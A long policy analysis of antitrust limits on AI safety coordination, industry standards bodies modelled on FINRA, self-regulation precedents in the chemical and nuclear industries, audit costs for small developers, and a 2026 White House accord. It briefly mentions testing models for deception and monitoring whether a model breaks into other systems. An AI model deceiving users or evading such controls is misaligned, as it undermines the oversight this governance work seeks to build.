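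Frontier developers would have struggled to stay under the 20% limit on combined market share, while 50 small deployers pooling their error counts would have met it easily. Two developers that tested each other's models might have qualified for the safety zone for research if three others continued their own research independently. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, so small firms lost the clearer of the two protections.

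The FTC split 3–2 over the withdrawal, and one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the commission. Felstead saw this as a sign that the agencies might be willing to write new guidelines. In 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement, but they do not appear to have issued one by early December.

The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity remains the most useful official text for AI industry bodies. It covers technical facts, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, which it distinguishes from prices, costs, output and business plans. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, it is a good model for reports of flaws and misuse but a poor one for agreements about capabilities or release dates. The clinic-software firm can't rely on the statement directly, because a missing dosage in a patient's summary is not an attack. The reasoning should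 still apply, because an error count reveals little about what a firm charges.

In September 2026 the DOJ was considering whether to update the 2014 statement for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, was running the antitrust division. In July President Trump had nominated Adam Candeub to lead it, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A new head may have other priorities.

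### The request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on developers to slow down together. The first step he proposed was to let independent evaluators work inside each company, which a developer can do without asking its competitors. The second was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate. A model that showed a dangerous ability, such as breaking into software by itself, would have to pass agreed safety checks before its developer went further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI.

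Amodei recognised that some of this was legally difficult. He wrote that the government could mediate or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would be an antitrust exemption, which permits agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson was hostile to the request, saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect established companies from challengers.

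Woodward was more welcoming but saw no need to change the law. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said nobody had asked. Mondaq reports that two former Biden administration officials agreed about the law. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, wrote that existing laws have no AI exemption. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the antitrust division, said that real collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

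These people were partly talking about different things. Lehane, Woodward and Kanter were right that developers can already discuss attacks, flaws and test methods, but Amodei was also right that an agreement to limit training is legally dangerous, which none of the officials disputed. His phrase "safety conversations" understated the plan the request was meant to support. By October, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

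Outside experts mostly opposed an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for one a ruse. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued more mildly that existing law leaves developers more room than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists about an exemption. The most common answer was that companies needed guidance but no exemption. One panellist recalled a long history of industries that set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another doubted that agencies may balance safety against lost competition at all, because of the *Professional Engineers* case.

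There is a reasonable case for a waiver. If a slowdown is needed and Congress is too slow to order one, current law bars the only people who could act in time from acting together. Someone who accepts that argument should still want conditions on the waiver, such as an official at every meeting, published minutes and an end date. Small firms would gain most from a condition that deployers send an observer, since they would otherwise learn about a delayed model from the companies that delayed it.

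### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails, argue that the companies made the deal in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his competitors' replies as the acceptance. The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI shared the essay about an hour after it appeared, writing "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement that day.

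The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's later remark that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, careful companies would have a reason to stop asking in public whether their safety plans are legal, because asking would help the people who sue them.

The plaintiffs don't dispute that AI may be dangerous, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

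That concession is consistent with *Noerr*, but the complaint also relies on a petition. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint cites a July statement in which laboratory staff asked the government to support a global slowdown. The statement mentioned "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. Signing it was probably protected, though under *Pennington* a judge may still admit a petition as evidence of what the companies were trying to achieve elsewhere.

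To win, the plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement, and "Dario is right" may be a promise to slow down or just an opinion about an essay. They must also show that the agreement harmed them. In a separate case, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers offered no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers to AI services could have the same difficulty showing what better model they would have had by now.

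Suppose the plaintiffs win, and ten million subscribers each received a service worth $1 a month less for six months. The subscribers' losses would be $60 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $180 million. The clinic-software firm would probably get none of it, because the proposed class covers people who pay for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and the firm rents its model through Bedrock.

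The case has so far been about procedure. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempts to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge refused to let it separate. That decision did not settle whether the companies had an agreement.

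### Ways to make safety work legally safer

The quickest way for competitors to check a plan is to describe it to the DOJ and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2000, the DOJ told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a programme for sharing cybersecurity information. Such a letter can't stop a private lawsuit, though a court may find it persuasive.

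A deployers' association could ask the DOJ for a letter about a shared error database or a model contract, and one request would serve all its members. The DOJ publishes its letters, so other small firms could copy an approved plan and pay for only a few hours of a lawyer's time. A letter about developers' joint testing would help deployers less directly, but deployers could ask the DOJ to consider who will see the results.

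Felstead wants the agencies to restore general guidelines, with either an explicit safe harbour for AI safety research or a statement that they will weigh its benefits. Companies would not have to apply individually, which would help those without lawyers. But another administration could withdraw the new guidelines, as happened to the old ones. Small firms would gain most if the 20% safety zone also returned, since a safe harbour for "frontier" research might not cover them.

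The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work. Courts must weigh the benefits of the research ventures it covers, and if the partners notify the antitrust agencies, a plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of about three times that amount. The Act covers joint experiments and testing, but not agreements that restrict marketing or divide a market, or exchanges of price information that the venture does not need.

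Felstead thinks these exclusions rule out most agreed pauses. He suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger and are transparent, limited in time and open to review. With transparency, deployers would at least know why a model was late. The pausing companies would still decide what counts as a danger, subject to that review.

Since 2004 the same statute has protected organisations that write standards, if they allow open participation, balance the interests involved, follow fair procedures, have an appeals process and decide by consensus. It does not protect the companies that take part. A closed group of developers could not claim this protection, so an AI body that wants it has a financial reason to let small firms in and hear their appeals.

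Congress could go further and pass an exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, modelled on the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. It would exempt the exchange of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk", while letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead sees considerable merit in the draft. A small firm could use the exemption to report a jailbreak, but a missing dosage would probably not count as a frontier risk. The draft also doesn't require developers to pass anything on to deployers, though Congress could add that duty in return for the protection.

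The Defense Production Act of 1950, a wartime law, has let the government sponsor and supervise voluntary agreements between competitors and has given the participants a defence against antitrust suits. Officials attend the meetings and keep a record, and companies outside the group can generally attend the sessions that draw up an agreement. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Small firms might prefer it to a waiver because it lets them join the discussions before the larger companies have settled the terms.

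### European rules on open standards

In the EU, Article 101 of the main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it makes an exception for those whose benefits outweigh the harm. Companies have to show that customers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that real competition survives. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation, meaning cooperation between competitors, explain how this applies to standards. A standard will normally raise no problem if

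- all competitors in the affected market can take part in writing it,
- the procedure is transparent, so that others can follow the work,
- nobody has to comply with it, and
- everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

An American body has to piece together similar advice from court decisions, while a European one can check its by-laws against a list. The guidelines accept a smaller group in some cases, such as when wider participation would prevent agreement on a standard. They add that a group can reduce the harm by keeping other interested parties informed and consulting them as the work goes on. Six developers could probably write a technical test under these rules if they showed others the drafts and let them use the finished test.

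The clinic-software firm may gain more from consultation than from a right to take part, because commenting on a draft takes far less time than attending meetings. The first condition also refers to competitors, but the firm is a customer of the developers, so its claim to be heard rests mainly on transparency.

European deployers have firmer guidance on joint purchasing, which is unlikely to harm competition under the guidelines if the buyers together have no more than 15% of both the market where they buy and the market where they sell. Fifty 20-person firms renting AI models would almost certainly be below that limit as buyers, but they might exceed it as sellers in a narrow market, such as software for clinics in one small country. A joint buying organisation would give them some of a large bank's bargaining power, which they could use to negotiate replies to error reports within ten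 days.

European law is no more lenient than American law toward an agreed slowdown. The EU's exemption for joint research does not cover agreements between competitors to limit their output, and it applies to competing partners only if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Agreements about safety features can be illegal too. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers had lawfully met to discuss technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, but they had also agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. Developers that adopted a common safety test and promised each other to do no more than pass it would be making the same kind of agreement.

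## Standards, audits and penalties in industry self-regulation

A common safety test does little good if nobody checks the results, or if a company can fail it without penalty. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want their Standards Authority for Frontier AI to provide common standards and qualified auditors. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine American brokerage firms or put them out of business. The AI plan has no comparable penalties so far.

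### From a federal body to a private one

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposed a private regulator under federal supervision. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Until experts agreed on a test of capabilities, a model could count as frontier if its training took 10^26 computing operations. Industry would pay for the regulator, and a federal agency could veto its decisions.

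Each year an outside auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings and plan fixes before the auditor finished the report. The report would then go to the regulator in confidence. Audits against common standards would come later.

An audit of this kind is only as demanding as the developer's framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear rules about who decides. If a framework promises only to "consider further safeguards" when a model becomes dangerous, the developer could pass the audit by discussing safeguards at one meeting, without adding any.

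In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis went further in July, proposing a standards body that would test models as well as review developers' paperwork. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. The body would update its tests about every three months at first, and later write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. Submission would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable, then required for release in the United States.

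Demis Hassabis proposed a watchdog whose board would have an independent majority, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives, in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Start-ups and universities with models below the frontier would be exempt. The watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown, which might need the antitrust waiver that Amodei later requested.

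The proposal was popular at first. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among its supporters and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful. The Trump administration considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* and Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026).

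Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk took their concerns about an industry-funded regulator to President Trump, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that industry would have run either regulator under discussion. The three executives were therefore not defending government regulation against industry control.

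### The plan in December 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. They had begun talking before Amodei's essay of 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The fullest account of their plan, by 李, gives the Standards Authority four main jobs:

- It would support outside organisations that test models before release.
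- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made.
- It would set qualifications for auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members thought it had too few resources. The group had discussed candidates for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as chair, though nobody had yet approached some of the people on its lists.

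Membership was undecided too. 李 reports that the authority did not expect to assess Meta or many open-model developers in its first round, but could include them once their models reached a threshold that the authority itself would set. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

The Information originally reported only a plan to launch the Standards Authority by early 2027. Some news aggregators have described it as already launched, but the companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December. Some company representatives still hoped for a link with the government later, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

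The companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They may therefore need auditors before the authority has certified any.

### A cartel, a barrier or a common standard

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who made the "cartel" charge, also asked "who gets to participate" in writing the guardrails, according to The Straits Times. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this concern, since any organisation could qualify by building a good enough model and independent experts would hold most of the board seats. The three founders' plan does not yet include either provision. A developer outside the first round would avoid the burden of being assessed, but it might also have no say in a test it has to pass two years later.

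Open-model developers fear that the standards will become a barrier to entry. Hassabis wants the same rules for open and closed models, but those rules would affect them differently. If a tester finds a flaw after release, a closed developer can repair its model for every customer at once, while an open developer can't repair the copies that people have downloaded. Open developers would therefore struggle to follow a rule that requires prompt repairs. Because nobody can withdraw those copies, there is also good reason to test open models carefully before release.

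The founders' best argument is that model reviews have so far been improvised. After the June export-control order, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its most powerful models with no established procedure. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times (*DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026) that reviewing models in an "ad hoc fashion" would not be sustainable. A predictable review would also help deployers. The 20-person firm that sells software to clinics could plan for a 30-day wait, but not for suddenly losing access to a model.

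Common audits would also give customers results to compare. Brundage (2026) observes that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. A large bank can send its own experts to question Anthropic and Google, but a firm of 20 people has to choose between them based on their marketing material.

Other critics accept the need for standards but doubt that industry can enforce them. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked for a precise timetable for moving from voluntary to mandatory review, with independent audits. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating new institutions, which may not solve the problem.

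In November, an expert group convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state, rather than industry, set the baseline standards and have the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), new state laws also create a framework for independent verification organisations and a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. An auditor might then need both the industry's certificate and a place on California's registry. The registry would be a useful check if the industry's requirements were weak, though small developers would probably pay for some of the duplication.

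### What FINRA has that the AI plan lacks

FINRA's powers come largely from an Act of Congress that requires almost every firm trading securities for the American public to join it. The table compares FINRA with what is known of the Standards Authority.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory, with narrow exceptions | Undecided |
| Government supervision | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | None at the start |
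| Board | Public majority, with some seats by firm size | No published rules |
| Fees | Published schedule | No published schedule |
| Checks | Examinations by its own staff | Certified outside auditors; own tests undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |

Expulsion is FINRA's strongest penalty because an expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. A developer expelled by the Standards Authority could keep selling its models unless governments, insurers or large customers required a certificate. An executive order alone could hardly have given an AI body FINRA's powers, so the stalled federal version would probably have needed a law eventually.

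Government supervision also protects members from their own regulator. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC could review the decision. A small broker that thinks larger competitors are using the rules against it can therefore appeal to officials those competitors don't pay. Nobody has described a similar appeals process for small AI developers.

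FINRA sorts firms by how many registered staff they have. Firms with up to 150 make up about nine in ten members and elect three governors. Those with 151 to 499 elect one, and larger firms elect three. The board has more than 20 seats, and public governors must outnumber industry governors. By the same reasoning as the earlier power calculation, the three small-firm governors can object to a rule but cannot block it.

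An AI body could copy these seats for small developers, but they would not help deployers. Deployers are more like investors, since they buy from the firms the body regulates. Investors depend on FINRA's public governors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that public members' conflicts of interest can gradually change whom such a board serves. Letting associations of deployers nominate a few governors would protect deployers more directly.

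### FINRA's record

FINRA's examiners visit risky firms every year and the safest about once every four years. They read records, check that the firm holds enough money and ask how it supervises its staff. The visits matter because a firm's written procedures may look fine while its brokers ignore them. The Standards Authority plans to certify outside auditors, who could do similar work if developers had to give them access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers now grant outsiders access one release at a time and at their discretion. They recommend contracts that tie several years of funding to guaranteed access, including access to models that developers use only internally.

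FINRA's largest penalty came in 2021, when it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $12.6 million in compensation to customers. The fine was about 6% of the company's revenue for the previous year, a large share for one case. But Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. For an AI developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $57 million fine would be about 0.6% of that revenue.

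FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted". It gave no firm that label in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some commercial interest in finding bad brokers.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, studied the records of about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Many who lost their jobs soon found work at another firm. But FINRA publishes these records, which made the study possible and lets investors look up a broker for free. A deployer would benefit a good deal from a similar public record of developers' failed audits and late incident reports.

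### FINRA's small firms

FINRA's fees are only mildly harder on small firms than on large ones. In the late 2010s, the main annual charge was $1,200 for a firm with $1 million in revenue, or 0.12% of revenue. A firm with $1 billion paid about $450,000, or 0.045%. Firms also pay for each registered employee, and new firms pay an application fee that started at $7,500.

Compliance work probably costs them much more. Even a small broker needs written supervisory procedures, an annual audit, an anti-money-laundering programme and a qualified person to oversee its financial reports. Small firms often hire that person part-time and share them with other firms. FINRA also publishes free templates, which save some legal costs.

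FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Small brokers often blame the cost of regulation for the decline, which is plausible, but commissions also fell, firms merged, and many advisers moved to businesses that FINRA does not regulate. Good figures for a small broker's total compliance cost are scarce, so nobody can say how much of the decline FINRA caused. An AI body could avoid this uncertainty by asking members from the start how many hours each audit took.

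### The chemical industry without sanctions

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no enforcement. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public came to distrust the whole industry. In response, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1988. Members had to follow codes on pollution, accidents and community relations, but they assessed their own compliance, and for years the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

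King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. They used government data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering about 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than comparable firms, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

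Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, compared four trade-association programmes and found that polluting firms were drawn to join mainly where members had little reason to fear expulsion. Membership may have attracted these firms because it gave them a respectable label and required little of them. A developer with weak safety practices would have the same reason to join an AI body that never penalises anyone, and customers would then be wrong to treat membership as a sign of good safety practices.

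Later research is more mixed. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from the type of firm that joins. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%, to roughly 1.3 a year per 100 plants instead of 4.3.

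One explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If so, voluntary AI standards should be better at preventing theft of a developer's model than at preventing missing dosages in patient summaries, which mostly hurt patients and the firm that sold the software. This is an inference from one industry, but it suggests focusing penalties on the mistakes that harm developers least.

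The chemical association started requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s. All these studies used data from before that change, so they are evidence about a weak version of self-regulation, not about audits.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every operator joined. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the companies expected another serious accident at any plant to threaten them all, so each had a strong interest in how safely the worst operator ran its plants.

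INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, spends about two weeks watching people work and then discusses the problems with the plant's managers. INPO grades the plant and keeps the grade from the public. But at a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how their plants compare, and few want their competitors to consider their plant the worst in the country.

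Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives soon left. The utilities' joint insurer added a financial incentive by requiring INPO membership and charging well-rated plants less.

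Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But the government had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. Rees's evidence, mainly interviews and documents, explains how INPO got managers to act but not how much of the improvement INPO caused.

Peer review can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep into the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's visits nor government inspections had caught it.

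Some researchers and officials doubted that INPO's methods would suit companies that compete. In 2011, the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar safety institute for oil companies, but warned that they guarded their technology from each other more than nuclear operators did. However, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not get worse, and improved on some measures, at nuclear plants that moved from regulated utilities to companies selling power in competitive markets.

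Those plants still faced the same regulator, so her result does not show that competitors can police each other without one. Frontier developers share a reputation, as the nuclear operators do, but no American agency can yet close down a badly run AI laboratory. Insurers could add some pressure by giving certified developers better terms.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American factories that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. The factories kept the promise more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but less often when they had made it under an explicit threat. Regular inspection may therefore do more than a single warning from the White House to make an AI industry body's self-regulation work.

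### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Nguyen and colleagues compare this problem to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They propose that only money from outside the industry fund the writing of safety specifications, while developers pay for shared testing tools.

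*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a different remedy. Factories there had always chosen and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers worked with the state's regulator to change this for about half of 473 factories, assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers later repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate figures.

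Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a factory as within the limit when it was over. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on lenient auditors. The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether a model might deceive its users. Still, the Standards Authority could copy most of these rules cheaply by assigning certified auditors to developers, paying them from members' fees and having a second team repeat a few tests.

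### How a fixed cost falls on a small developer

Much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on the developer's size, because the auditor has to understand any developer's safety framework, inspect its security and read its records. Suppose this costs $1.5 million a year, plus $250,000 for each model released. A large developer with $10 billion in revenue and eight new models pays $3.5 million, or 0.035% of revenue. A small one with $20 million in revenue and one new model pays $1.75 million, or 8.75% of revenue, which is 250 times the large developer's share.

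The simplest remedy is to exempt small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue whose models exceed a computing threshold. But growing past a sharp threshold can be expensive. If a body exempted developers with less than $100 million in revenue, one that grew from $99 million to $101 million would spend $1.75 million of the extra $2 million on the audit.

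Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a small company can release a very capable open model. Hassabis's threshold depends on what the model can do, which makes more sense for deciding whom to test, though revenue is a better guide to who should pay.

Other remedies keep the audit but reduce its cost. A body could give a small developer a full audit every third year and a $200,000 check of its documents in the two years between. Small developers could also hire one auditor together. If $1 million of the fixed cost is for designing tests and building tools, ten developers could share that part and pay $100,000 each. The auditor would have to keep each company's plans secret from the others to avoid problems with competition law. The table compares the average yearly cost of these arrangements for the small developer.

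| Arrangement | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Own full audit every year | $1,750,000 | 8.75% |
| Pooled full audit every year | $850,000 | 4.25% |
| Own full audit every third year | $717,000 | 3.6% |
| Pooled full audit every third year | $417,000 | 2.1% |
| Pooled full audit every year, paid for by an equal levy on all developers' revenue | $23,500 | 0.12% |

Only the levy makes the burden equal. With one large developer and ten small ones, it would raise the large developer's bill from $3.5 million to about $11.8 million. The large developer would surely complain, but it might accept the increase if an accident at a small company could lead to new restrictions on everyone. A levy also pays auditors from a common fund, as in Gujarat.

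A full audit every third year saves money but carries some risk, because a developer may replace its model several times between audits. The industry body could require an early audit whenever a new model passes a set capability test. Small developers whose models improve slowly would still save most of the money, while those whose models improve quickly would pay for more audits.

### Letting deployers rely on the developer's certificate

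Deployers could save more than anyone if one audit of a model served all the companies that use it. Suppose 5,000 firms build on a model and each would otherwise have to spend $25,000 to check its security and safeguards. Together they would spend $125 million, mostly on the same tests. Even if the large developer passed on the whole $3.5 million cost of its audit through higher prices, the firms would pay an average of $700 each.

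In cloud computing, an accountant already examines a company's security and writes a report, often of a type called SOC 2, which customers read instead of inspecting the data centre. The report usually lists what customers must do themselves, such as removing the accounts of staff who leave. A certificate for an AI model could do the same, and could also list the exact version and settings that the auditor tested, describe uses that the tests did not cover and state that customers will be warned if it lapses.

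Google's proposal would make this difficult because audit reports would go to the regulator in confidence. Some secrecy is necessary, since a full report might reveal how to get past a model's safeguards. Nguyen and colleagues suggest levels of disclosure, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A deployer would need a little more than a rating, and a two-page public summary could describe what the auditor tested without explaining any attack.

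A certificate based on Hassabis's tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and deception, but it would not help the clinic-software firm decide whether the model leaves out dosages. The firm would have to run its own test each time the model changed, perhaps on 200 old patient notes with known answers. If a fault caused harm, it would be fair to let the firm rely on the certificate for what the auditor had tested and to hold the firm responsible for omitted dosages, provided the developer had warned it before changing the model.

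## Safety talks convened by governments

Since 2023, governments have called many meetings about AI safety, some for half a dozen companies and others for about a thousand participants. A 20-person firm can't make a frontier developer warn it before changing a model, but a government can invite both to the same meeting and write what they agree into law.

### What changes when a government calls the meeting

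A government chooses whom to invite to safety talks and pays for the meeting itself, unlike an industry body, which has to attract members and relies on their dues. Large companies have good reason to attend because the government can regulate them, buy from them or exclude them from the next meeting.

A government can also give small firms free seats, though taking part still uses staff time. At the same assumed rate of $800 a day, paying ten small firms for half a day each per week would cost $208,000 a year.

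The number of participants limits how much each can say. In a two-hour meeting, six participants would have 20 minutes each, 50 would have less than two and a half minutes, and 1,000 would have about seven seconds. Large meetings therefore rely on written comments, and somebody has to decide which ones to use.

Agreement is also harder to reach when more people attend. Britain capped its 2023 AI summit at 100 people from 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in 2025. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the larger guest list made consensus much more difficult, although it helped France attract investment.

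### Six companies at the White House

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, as set out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

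- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They took on no new legal duties, though the text leaves room for later laws. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

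Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. This matters to deployers because many of them rent models through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's promises cover its own work on Fable 5.2, but Amazon made no promises about how it runs the model on Bedrock.

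On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates for them to act. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to meet to review compliance. An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit against.

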